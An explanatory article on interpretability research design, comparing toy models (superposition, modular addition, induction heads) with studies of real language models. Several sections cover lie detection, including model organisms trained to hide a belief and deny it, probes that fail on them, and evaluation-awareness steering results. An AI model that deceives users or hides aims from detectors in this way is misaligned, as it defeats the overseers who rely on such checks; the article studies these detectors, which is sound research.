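# Simple and realistic setups in interpretability research

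## The parts of an interpretability experiment

Interpretability research tries to explain how a neural network produces its output. Developers design the training process, but training shapes the procedures inside the network, so a language model can translate or write code without its developers knowing how. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) gives a practical test for understanding a network: knowledge of its mechanisms should let people predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve another practical goal such as controlling it. Interpretability research has one advantage over biology. A network is a closed, deterministic system that people built, as *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) points out, and anyone with a copy can inspect and change every number in it.

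Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and usually another operation processes each token's vector separately. The layer adds the results to the vector. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

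An activation is the vector of numbers a network computes at one layer for one token. A prompt of 100 tokens in a model with 80 layers gives 8,000 activations. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes a model's internal state as a long list of numbers without a clear meaning, in which each concept involves many neurons (single entries in the list) and each neuron is involved in many concepts.

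Researchers can read activations by running the network on some text, recording the vectors and looking for a pattern that correlates with a property of the text. They can also intervene by changing the model's input or activations and measuring the effect on the output. Patching, for example, replaces an activation from one run with the matching activation from another, while steering adds a chosen direction to the activations as the model generates text.

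### Five choices

Anyone who sets up such an experiment has to settle five things, and each has a simple and a realistic option.

| Choice | Simple option | Realistic option |
|---|---|---|
| Network | One or a few layers, trained for the experiment | A large language model that people use |
| Behaviour and inputs | Short sequences or sentences from a template | Open-ended conversations and tasks |
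| Access to activations | Vectors saved from one run | A live model, open to changes as it generates text |
| Reading method | A linear probe for one property chosen beforehand | A sparse autoencoder or another method that takes the whole activation apart |
| Scoring | Comparison with known labels | A grader who reads open-ended output |

**Network.** Researchers can train a small network many times over because each run takes little compute. With a toy model (a small network trained on a simple task), they can also hope to analyse the workings completely. But a small network may lack the behaviour they want to study. In *Caught in the Act*, for example, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell deceptive from non-deceptive arguments. The probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), but reached 70–80% accuracy on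 models above 7 billion and more than 90% on versions trained to reason at length.

**Behaviour and inputs.** A template such as "The city of [city] is in [country]" yields thousands of statements in seconds, each with a label that nobody disputes. That label is the ground truth, meaning the correct answer to the experiment's question, known independently of the method under test. Real conversations are slow to collect, and somebody has to label them. For a behaviour such as lying, the label also depends on what the model internally represents as true, which nobody can look up. Researchers can get around this by using a model organism, a language model trained to have a known, often hidden, behaviour.

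**Access.** Researchers can save activations to disk and rerun an analysis without running the model again, but they have to run the model to see how an intervention would change its output. Many groups lack the hardware for large open models, although remote services help. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) used a 70-billion-parameter model that ran remotely on the National Deep Inference Fabric. Usually, only the company that owns a closed commercial model has full access to it.

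**Reading method.** A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression trained to read a property from activations. It multiplies each entry of the activation vector by a learned weight and adds up the products. For example, a high sum might count as "true" and a low one as "false". In a typical setup, *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) takes the final token's activation at one layer, trains the probe for 1,000 steps on 70% of the statements, and tests it on the other 30%. More complex probes are not necessarily better. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compares four kinds of probe on true and false statements and finds that two linear ones do better than a small neural network.

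A probe finds only the property that its labels describe. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained without labels to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each unit of the dictionary, called a latent, fires on only some tokens, so an SAE can reveal concepts that nobody thought to look for. However, researchers must first train the SAE and then work out what its latents represent, without labels to check against. Sharkey and colleagues treat probing as a concept-based method, which starts from a concept and looks for the part of the network that represents it, and SAEs as a reverse-engineering method, which starts from the parts and tries to discover their function.

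**Scoring.** When answers are labelled as lies or honest, researchers can calculate a detector's score directly, often as balanced accuracy or AUROC. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies the detector catches and the share of honest answers it lets through. AUROC is the chance that the detector scores a random lie above a random honest answer. For both, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An AUROC near 0 means that the detector almost always scores honest answers above lies. Open-ended text has no labels to score against, so researchers often use a judge, a language model that grades the text. A judge can grade thousands of answers that would take a person weeks, but it makes mistakes. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) used a judge to filter their model-written answers, and the first author then checked the remaining 8,916 by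 hand.

### One question, from four tokens to a trained liar

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) uses a one-layer transformer to study whether a language model represents that a statement is false. Each statement has four tokens: a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute. Each of the 512 subjects has one correct attribute. In 99% of the training sequences both attributes are correct, and in the rest both are random. If the first attribute is wrong, the second must therefore be random, so a network that detects the wrong attribute can predict the second one better.

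The researchers had every activation from every stage of training, and labels that were correct by construction. They fitted linear probes throughout training. The network memorised the correct attributes within the first 1,000 batches, but a probe could separate true sequences from false ones only after about 7,500 batches, and this ability appeared abruptly.

They could also explain why. In an even simpler version of the network, a subject and its correct attribute contribute vectors that partly cancel, so their sum is shorter after a true pair than after a false one. A normalisation step then rescales the vector to a fixed length, which turns the difference in length into one that a linear probe can detect. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that in this version no linear probe on the attribute token would work without the normalisation. The explanation is thorough, but it covers a very small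 network, and they think it unlikely that the same mechanism operates in real language models.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, kept the sentences simple but used real models, the LLaMA-2 family with up to 70 billion parameters. To find the relevant activations, they saved those from a run on "The city of Toronto is in Canada" and patched them one at a time into a run on "The city of Chicago is in Canada", checking which ones pushed the model's answer from FALSE towards TRUE. One group was over the end of the statement and its full stop, and they trained their probes on activations from there. On the two larger models, a probe trained only on comparisons of numbers ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four") classified Spanish–English translations as true or false with more than 95% accuracy. A probe that had only learned something about numbers would be unlikely to do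 this. But because all the statements are uncontroversial, Marks and Tegmark concede that the probes may have learned something close to truth, such as whether a statement is commonly believed, rather than truth itself.

At the realistic end, researchers worry about a capable model that has picked up a hidden aim in training and lies to protect it. Nobody has a verified example of one, so Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, built 13 model organisms from two 27-billion-parameter models as the closest substitute they could make. One of them treats its user as a woman. It uses feminine forms when asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, but denies having any information about the user's gender when asked directly.

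It is hard to establish whether a model is lying. A model trained to deny something may now treat the denial as true, or may have learned the words as a reflex, and it isn't lying in either case. Cooney and colleagues therefore kept only answers where the chain of thought (the reasoning that a model writes out before it replies) showed that the model held the belief it denied. They acknowledge that this is circular, because showing that a model holds a belief it denies is already a form of lie detection. A test set can therefore contain only lies that some method can detect.

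A probe of an established design had a median balanced accuracy of 0.85 on lies induced by a prompt, but only 0.52 on the trained organisms, barely better than guessing. A new probe, which reads the model's activation while the model answers the question "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. A judge that read the chain of thought reached 0.82, though partly because the researchers had used the chain of thought to pick the test cases.

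### Four questions to ask of a result

**Is it repeatable?** Ravfogel and colleagues averaged over five runs with different random seeds, which takes little compute for a one-layer network. Larger experiments offer fewer chances to catch mistakes. A widely cited probe from 2025 was reported to catch at least 96% of deceptive answers at a false-alarm rate of 1%. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they found a discrepancy in the released code that set the alarm threshold. Correcting it lowered the figure to 73.2%.

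A probe may not measure what it is meant to, because it will use anything that correlates with the label in its training data. Von Klinski and colleagues tested for this with questions where the correct answer breaks an instruction. For example, the model is told to add 7 and 6 and answer in square brackets, but the correct answer appears as "(13)" and the wrong one as "[11]". One probe, trained on plain true and false statements in a chat format, had separated true from false answers with an AUROC of 0.899 when the model played characters such as a flat-earther. On the bracket test it scored 0.105, because its scores tracked obedience more closely than truth. Of the nine earlier probes in their results table, eight scored below 0.5 (chance level) on this test, and the ninth ranked answers backwards on another test.

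Al Zami and colleagues ran into a similar problem with a benchmark in which models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions. Nearly all the lies are denials, so checking whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916 without looking inside the model. They then compared only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer.", of which 78 were lies and 112 were honest. At the middle layer of the 70-billion-parameter model, directions built from deceptive and honest role-play now separated the lies from the honest replies no better than random directions can.

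**Does it show cause, or only correlation?** A probe can detect information that the network doesn't use. Marks and Tegmark tested for this by adding a probe's direction to the activations of false statements and measuring how far the model's output moved towards TRUE. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model treats the false statement just like a true one. They trained two kinds of probe on sentences about cities and applied both to Spanish translations in the 13-billion-parameter model. The direction from logistic regression, which looks for the best dividing line, scored 0.13, while the direction from the average false activation to the average true one scored 0.77. The two probes were about equally accurate at classifying the same translations, so comparing their accuracy would not have revealed this difference.

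Interventions also need controls. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (the safety report that accompanies the model), Anthropic reports that misbehaviour in automated audits rose modestly when it steered the model away from internal signs that it was being tested. Steering against random SAE latents had a similar but weaker effect, and Anthropic concluded that some of the rise probably came from the disturbance caused by steering itself.

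**Does it transfer?** A finding may hold for other inputs but not for other networks, or the reverse. On three of four models, the role-play directions of Al Zami and colleagues ranked lies from several datasets better than probes trained on a single dataset did. They failed on the fourth model, Qwen, even after a second round of role-play in which it stayed in character far more often.

### Realism has several dimensions

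The five choices vary separately, so an experiment can be realistic in some ways and artificial in others. The Claude Opus 4.5 work used a commercial model, about as realistic as a network gets, with full access to its internals, but many of its scenarios were invented. When Anthropic's staff had the model write the user's side of some of them, the imaginary user sometimes said that this was a test. Marks and Tegmark also used real models, but gave them sentences that nobody would type into a chatbot. Ravfogel and colleagues trained small transformers of two, five and nine layers on factual sentences in ordinary English, and again saw memorisation first and a readable truth signal later.

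Since the dimensions are separate, researchers can change one and hold the others fixed. Cooney and colleagues did this to find out why their probes had failed on the trained organisms. They went back to the untrained models and used a prompt to produce the gender-hiding behaviour. The established probe did poorly on this kind of lie even without the training, so training could not fully explain its failure. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its decline. The study did not cover another dimension, training a model to evade the detectors.

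## Small networks and algorithmic tasks

Researchers who want to add realism one step at a time need a starting point they understand completely, which toy models are meant to provide. The term comes from physics, where the Ising model reduces a magnet to atoms that interact only with their neighbours, yet still reproduces the critical temperature above which a magnet loses its magnetism. Physicists can simplify only their model of the world, but AI researchers control both the network and the data, as Liu (2026) points out in *When I say "toy models", what do I mean?*. Liu therefore also uses the term for setups where only the network or only the data is simple.

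To build a simple setup, a researcher picks a puzzling property of real networks, writes a rule that generates data likely to produce it, and trains the smallest network that still shows it. To analyze the trained network fully, the researcher finds formulas for what its parts compute, replaces the parts with those formulas, and checks that the output stays the same. This check can cover every possible input. For example, adding two numbers that can each take 113 values gives only 12,769 possible inputs.

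### Superposition: five features in two dimensions

One explanation for why a single neuron is involved in many concepts is superposition, in which the network stores more features (properties of the input, such as a mention of a particular person) than it has dimensions, so the features have to share dimensions. Nobody has a list of a real network's features to check this explanation against, so Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) made up the features themselves in *Toy Models of Superposition*.

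Their input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. Each number is 0 with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise falls anywhere between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to recover it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU sets negative numbers to 0, and b is a learned offset called the bias. Column i of the matrix W, written Wᵢ, is the direction that represents feature i. Training minimises the squared error between x and x′, with each feature's error weighted by its importance Iᵢ.

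When a network has two dimensions to represent five features, the number it keeps depends on sparsity. When every feature is always active, the network gives the two most important ones perpendicular directions and drops the other three. At 80% sparsity it keeps four, arranged in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it keeps all five, and their directions form a pentagon.

In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72° apart and the others are 144° apart. If every direction has length 1, neighbours have a dot product of cos 72° = 0.31, and the others have a dot product of cos 144° = −0.81. Suppose only feature 1 is active, with value 1, and the bias is 0. The values before the ReLU are then 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The ReLU removes the negative values, but features 2 and 5 still appear faintly active, which is called interference. A network can remove this interference by making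 the directions about 1.2 times as long and setting the bias to about −0.45, which gives outputs of 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0.

When features 1 and 3 are both active with value 1, the same network returns 0, 0.45, 0, 0, 0. It outputs zero for both active features and a positive value for feature 2, which is inactive. At 90% sparsity, two or more of the five features are active together on only 8% of inputs, so the occasional error is worth it. At 50% sparsity, this would happen on 81% of inputs.

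The ReLU matters as much as the sparsity. For a network without one, Elhage and colleagues give the loss as roughly

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

The first sum falls when the network represents a feature. The second rises whenever two feature directions overlap, whether the overlap is positive or negative, which makes extra features not worth representing. With a ReLU and one fully active feature, the overlap term becomes Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)². This term is 0 if the overlap is negative or if it is small enough for a negative bias to cancel. Opposite directions therefore add no loss until both features are active at once.

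The model is simple enough that researchers could predict its results before training it. For two features in one dimension, they calculated the loss of three options: keep only the first feature, keep only the second, or store both in opposite directions. They used this to map which option should have the lowest loss at each combination of sparsity and relative importance. They then trained ten networks for every point on the map and found the same regions, with sharp boundaries between them.

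None of this shows that language models do the same. The researchers chose sparse features, and more features than dimensions, because they believed real data was like that. They found it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks" and suspected that the neat geometry, which also included triangles and tetrahedrons, was partly a quirk of the toy model. Researchers can also use this setup to generate synthetic activations with known features for testing SAEs.

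### Adding on a circle

Superposition concerns how a network stores information. The best-known toy model of how a network calculates comes from *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, where the sum starts again from 0 when it reaches 113, just as 10 o'clock plus 3 hours is 1 o'clock. The network learned from 30% of the possible pairs and soon memorised them, but it kept failing on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%, a delayed jump called grokking.

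A programmer would solve the task in one line, by adding the numbers and taking the remainder. The network learned something else:

1. It places a and b on a circle by computing cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number, the frequency.
2. It adds the two angles with the identities cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
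3. For every candidate answer c, it computes cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc). This equals 1 when c is correct and is smaller otherwise.
4. It does the same for five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the results.

One frequency would not be enough to separate the correct answer clearly from every wrong one. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 lands one step from the right place on the circle and scores 0.998, while the correct answer scores 1. At the other four frequencies, the same wrong answer scores −0.99, 0.82, 0.99 and −0.42. If all five frequencies have equal weight, the wrong answer totals 1.4 and the correct answer totals 5.

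Nanda and colleagues tested the account by replacing the network's outputs with a weighted sum of the five cosines. This sum explained 95% of the variance in the original outputs and gave a lower loss than the network. Deleting every part of the network's output outside the five frequencies reduced the loss by 70%. When they removed the ten directions in the last hidden layer that carry these frequencies, the network did worse than guessing.

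Once the researchers knew the algorithm, they could follow its development during training. The circular solution grew steadily between passes 1,400 and 9,400, while accuracy on unseen pairs hardly changed. Accuracy jumped afterwards, as weight decay (a penalty on large weights) removed the memorised answers. The sudden change in behaviour therefore had a gradual cause, which nobody could have seen from the outputs alone. Even so, the researchers could not predict when the jump would come.

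### A second algorithm for the same task

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call this the Clock algorithm. They trained similar one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59, and in some of them fixed the attention so that it treated all tokens equally. The networks with fixed attention also learned to add perfectly and placed the numbers on circles, but they took the midpoint between the two numbers' points instead of adding their angles.

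On a clock face, all pairs of hours with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre. To find the sum, a network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on, or which slice of the pizza. A candidate c then scores

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

which is the Clock score times a factor that depends on how far apart a and b are. The factor has a visible effect. The hours 1 and 7 lie opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8. From this circle alone the network cannot tell a sum of 8 from a sum of 10. It makes up for this with several circles that fail on different pairs. In one network, a single circle gave 32.8% accuracy and three together gave 91.4%. On each of these circles the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the outputs, and the Clock formula about 75%.

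Zhong and colleagues then varied how much of the learned attention a network kept. As the amount increased, the result switched sharply from Pizza to Clock, at a point that depended on the network's width. Many networks fitted neither description. Among networks that solved the task, only 34% of those with one layer and 6–12% of those with two to four layers arranged the numbers in clean circles. The study does not establish what the others compute.

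Nanda and colleagues correctly identified the method their network used and confirmed the result with other seeds, depths and moduli, but a modest change to the architecture produced a network that got the same perfect score with a different method. This seriously limits what a full analysis of one network can establish.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that, at a more abstract level of description, Clock and Pizza are two versions of one strategy, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, 10 is the only whole number below 91 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, although several numbers fit each condition alone. In the trained networks, each neuron fires only for a group of answers that lie close together on its own circle,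 and combining a handful of frequencies narrows the groups down to one answer. The theory predicts that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, which McCracken and colleagues confirmed across a wide range of prime and composite moduli.

Someone who wants to edit a network's weights needs to know whether it uses the Clock or the Pizza algorithm, but the strategy the two share is more useful for predicting what an unfamiliar network will learn. Researchers were slow to agree on how networks do modular addition, even though the task is simple.

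### Addition in real language models

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) looked for the Clock algorithm in three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B, using ordinary sums of two numbers up to 99. The models represent each number as a point on a helix, which combines circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 with a straight line that tracks the number's size. Interventions confirmed that the models use this helix when they add. The periods suit decimal notation, whereas the frequencies in the toy model had no such meaning. The straight line is necessary because ordinary sums don't wrap around. Kantamneni and Tegmark concluded that the models turn the helices for a and b into one for a+b, but they could not isolate the step that does this. Nanda and colleagues had been able to write out that step in the toy model as trigonometric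 identities.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku works out 36 + 59. They found two parallel paths. One estimates the rough size of the answer, the other works out its last digit from the final digits 6 and 9, and together they give 95. The last-digit path does addition modulo 10, so the model performs the toy task as part of ordinary addition. But this path looked more like a memorised table than a rotation. Part of the difference may come from the method they used, which breaks activations into separate features and so tends to show a table's entries more readily than a smooth circle.

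Calendar questions are a closer match. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that language models represent the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. They intervened on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and showed that these models use the circles to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday.

Researchers have so far found the toy model's circles in language models, but not the complete algorithm. The toy model was still useful because Kantamneni and Tegmark learned from it what to look for. Without it, few people would have thought to search a language model for trigonometry.

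### Superposition and induction heads at scale

The evidence for superposition in real models is good, although less direct than in the toy model. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained probes on seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each probe could use only a few neurons. In the early layers, single neurons responded to many unrelated word combinations, and it took several neurons together to pick out a particular phrase, as we would expect from superposition. In the middle layers, however, some features seemed to have a neuron of their own.

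*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) rest on the superposition hypothesis, and that by mid-2024 researchers were using them to extract features from models with billions of parameters. SAEs are weaker evidence for that hypothesis than they might appear. The researcher chooses the size of an SAE's dictionary, so having more latents than the activation has dimensions doesn't show how many features the model holds.

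*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) used the toy model to study why larger language models have lower loss. It trained a version with 1,000 features and used weight decay to vary the amount of superposition. With little superposition, the network represents only the common features. With a lot, all the features overlap, and the loss falls in inverse proportion to the number of dimensions. The paper reports that open language models follow this second pattern.

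The toy model needs revision to account for the calendar circles, however, because it treats every feature as a single number with a single direction. A day of the week needs two dimensions, and a tool that looks for separate directions may break the circle into pieces.

A transformer layer's attention consists of several heads that work in parallel. An induction head is one that continues repeated text. If "Mary Smith" appeared earlier and the current token is "Mary", it raises the probability of "Smith". A head in an earlier layer first marks each token with the one before it. The induction head then attends to the token marked "Mary" and copies it. Researchers at Anthropic worked out this mechanism in two-layer transformers that had only attention layers.

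*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied more than 30 transformers over the course of training, the largest with 13 billion parameters. Induction heads appeared in models of all sizes that had more than one layer, at about the time the models became much better at in-context learning, which is using earlier text to predict later text. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most of this ability. They could test this in small attention-only models by removing heads, but for the large models their evidence was mainly that the heads formed at about the same time as the ability improved.

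Later evidence weakens the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) removed heads from 12 language models and measured how well the models could still pick up a task from a few examples. Removing induction heads hurt performance less than removing function-vector heads, whose output encodes which task the examples show. The gap was widest in the larger models. Many function-vector heads had been induction heads earlier in training.

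In *What's the difference*, Liu distinguishes "shrinkage", where something seen in small models fades in large ones, from "transformation", where it turns into something else. Induction heads seem to show a bit of both. They exist in large models and still copy text, but the ability that made them famous depends largely on what some of them turn into.

### A simpler network on natural data

Researchers can simplify only the network and leave the data unchanged. In *Weight-sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained language models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero, about 999 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections for a researcher to follow.

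To study a behaviour, the researchers deleted every part of the model that the behaviour did not need. In one task, the model had to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the circuit that remained, one neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and the second's to copy its type to the end of the string. Averaged over the tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss.

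For a given size, a sparser model predicts text less well, and Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability. Larger models improve the trade-off, but the team could not scale beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. The behaviours they studied were also simple and hand-picked, although the training data was natural. A sparse model is also a different network from the one a company deploys, so an explanation of the first carries over to the second only if both learned the same method. The Clock and Pizza results are a reason not to assume that they did. Gao and colleagues have tried to link sparse models to existing dense ones, but describe the results as preliminary.

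### A real model on a narrow template

Researchers can also make the opposite compromise, keeping a real model but restricting its inputs. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". It traced the answer, "Mary", to 26 attention heads, which together seemed to find the names, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that is left.

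That procedure works for the template but not for English in general. Stephen Casper, a critic of this line of research, tried a story in which Alice reminds Bob that it is Charlie's birthday and that Charlie wants roller skates, so Bob gives a pair of skates to someone. "Charlie" appears twice and "Alice" once, so the procedure would choose Alice, but GPT-2 small correctly chose Charlie.

*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tested this systematically with sentences that also repeat the recipient's name. The three-step procedure should fail on these sentences, but the model and the circuit both did well. The circuit used all its original heads, with some extra connections. Wang and colleagues had found the right parts of the network, but their explanation of those parts held only for their template.

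A template study can mislead more than a toy model does, because a real model's components also do other work on other text, which the template hides. A toy network does only its task, so a wrong explanation will fail on some input that the researcher can check. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found that the sentences that most strongly activated a given neuron in the language model BERT showed a clear pattern within one dataset and a different, equally clear one in the next. The bracket test described earlier, on which a truth probe turned out to track obedience, exposed the same kind of mistake. Readers are also more cautious about a result from a one-layer network that adds numbers than about a finding on GPT-2, which they are more likely to take as a finding about language models in general.

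This is a reason to test real models on varied inputs, not to avoid them. Casper's test with the Charlie sentence took one prompt. Work on a toy model would not have revealed which heads GPT-2 uses.

### Are toy problems tractable for the wrong reasons?

Casper makes a broader objection in *EIS V Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research* (2023). To explain a network, a researcher has to form a hypothesis about its mechanism and then test it. Casper argues that forming the hypothesis is hard because it amounts to writing a program that matches the network's behaviour. Computer scientists have studied this problem, called program synthesis, for decades, and their methods do not scale well. Toy tasks avoid the difficulty because a person can write the program by hand, but if the program is that easy to write, the task did not need a neural network. Harmful behaviour in an advanced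 system is unlikely to be that simple, so we learn little from success on toy tasks, and Casper would rather see researchers automate the search for hypotheses.

One commenter replied that many toy problems in science have led to theories about real ones. Casper accepted this, but said that toy work should eventually produce tools that engineers prefer to the alternatives. After six years of research on circuits, he saw no clear trend towards this. Potts, who defends interpretability against its sceptics, also wants more work on problems that matter in themselves.

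*The Pea the Mouse and the LLM*, an unsigned forum post, argues for starting with small networks by analogy with biology. Mendel studied peas because their traits were easy to count, and laboratory mice are useful even though many drugs that cure them fail in people. Similarly, the post argues, researchers can learn from small networks what a real explanation looks like, then ask which principles hold in large ones. The analogy is fair, but it doesn't show how much studying small networks helps. Interpretability researchers have only a few cases to judge from, whereas medicine has trials that show how often results in mice carry over to people.

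Those cases don't support Casper's premise as he states it. Addition modulo 113 is trivial to program, but the network had learned a different program, and finding it took expert work, so a network's mechanism can be hard to work out even when its task is easy. The results also had some use, since the circles, superposition and induction heads were all found in language models too.

The record supports his larger point. Each time, researchers carried over an idea about what to look for, but not the full explanation with its formulas and its check of every input. The successes in real models concern adding, copying and working out weekdays, which are also tasks a person could program. No toy model has yet led to a comparable account of a behaviour that nobody knows how to program, such as deciding whether to deceive a user. Nanda and colleagues said that their analysis took a lot of manual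 work and that larger models would need automated methods.

Liu addresses the problem of transfer by moving from the toy model to the real one in small steps, changing one feature at a time. If the two models behave differently, the step where the behaviour changes is informative. Zhong and colleagues did this when they varied the attention and found the point where networks switch from the Pizza algorithm to the Clock algorithm. Liu also describes a harder case, in which a student he supervised saw an odd effect in an image generator and reproduced it with a tiny network on two-dimensional data, but could not tell whether the two effects had the same cause. Liu suggested keeping the full-sized network and cutting its training data to ten images, one for each kind of object.

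## Testing interpretability tools on data with known answers

When an SAE or a circuit-finding method gives a strange result on a language model, it is hard to tell whether the tool is faulty or the model really is strange. Researchers can test the tool by building a setup whose correct answer they know beforehand. In *Tracr*, Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) compare interpretability research without such tests to inventing a microscope lens without ever pointing it at a familiar shape.

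### Networks with known circuits

Tracr is a compiler that turns a short, readable program into the weights of a transformer, without any training. One example program calculates, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. For "xacx", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. In the compiled network, one layer marks each token as x or not x, and an attention head then averages the marks. Every variable in the program has its own dimensions in the activations, so a researcher can check whether a probe finds a variable in the correct dimensions.

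Compiled networks look very different from trained ones because they have mostly zero weights and no superposition. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by training a compression of their activations. They cut the letter-counting network from 14 dimensions to 6 without hurting its performance. A compressed sorting network stayed almost perfectly accurate but encoded each token's target position differently from the original program, so the program no longer described it exactly. They advise treating passing a test on a compiled network as a minimum requirement for a tool.

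In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) controlled which circuit a network learns during training. They assigned each step of a known program to a component of the network, such as an attention head. During training, they swapped in that component's activation from a different input, and penalised the network unless its output changed as the program's would under the same swap. They did the same to components with no assigned step, but penalised any change in the output. The resulting 86 small transformers have weights that resemble those of ordinary trained networks.

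Gupta and colleagues used 16 of these networks to compare automatic methods for finding circuits. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly beat Subnetwork Probing, which uses gradients (the signals that guide training) to select components. An earlier comparison, which relied mostly on circuits found by hand, had not shown which of the two was better.

Gupta and colleagues describe their benchmark as a worst-case analysis, arguing that a method that cannot find the circuit in such a small network will not give faithful results on a leading language model. But the gradients in these networks were unusually small, possibly because of the special training, and Gupta and colleagues think this could explain why some gradient-based methods did badly. A method could therefore fail on the benchmark for a reason that doesn't apply to ordinary networks.

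They did not test SAEs, because each network performs only one task and has too few features.

### Synthetic activations

An SAE takes only activations as input, so researchers can generate the activations themselves instead of taking them from a network, and they have often done this on a small scale. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) builds each vector from 5 of 100 random directions in 50 dimensions, then adds a constant to one entry to study the effect of extreme values. By default, its SAEs have 100 latents, of which 5 fire at a time, to match the data. Researchers can't match an SAE to a real model this exactly because they don't know how many features the model has.

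Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, argue that such datasets are too small, and too different from one another, for comparing SAE designs. They offer a larger standard version, which they generate as follows:

1. Draw 16,384 random directions of length 1 in 768 dimensions, one for each feature, and adjust them slightly to reduce overlap. With about 21 features per dimension, they are in superposition. On average, a feature's absolute cosine similarity to its closest neighbour is about 0.15, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means parallel.
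2. Give each feature i a firing probability pᵢ. A few features are common and most are rare, as with words in a language. The probabilities range from 0.4 down to 0.0005.
3. For each sample, draw a number gᵢ for every feature from a normal distribution, with weak correlations between features. Feature i fires if gᵢ > Φ⁻¹(1 − pᵢ), where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a cut-off on the normal curve. The cut-off is 0.25 for a probability of 0.4 and 3.29 for a probability of 0.0005.
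4. Apply a hierarchy. Of the features, 10,880 form 128 trees, in which a child can fire only if its parent does, just as a golden retriever has to be a dog. At most one child of each parent can fire at a time, since an animal cannot be both a dog and a bird. The probabilities in step 3 include a correction for the firings that these rules remove.
5. Give each firing feature a random strength cᵢ, typically between 4 and 5. A child's strength also rises and falls with its parent's.
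6. Multiply each feature's direction dᵢ by its strength, add up the results, and add a constant vector b:

a = Σᵢ cᵢdᵢ + b

On average, 34 features are active in each sample. The SAE trains only on the vectors a, but the researcher also knows which features produced them. One graphics processor generates about 300,000 samples per second, and training an SAE on 200 million of them takes 15 to 20 minutes. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend an SAE with 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because they believe that SAEs for real models also have too few latents.

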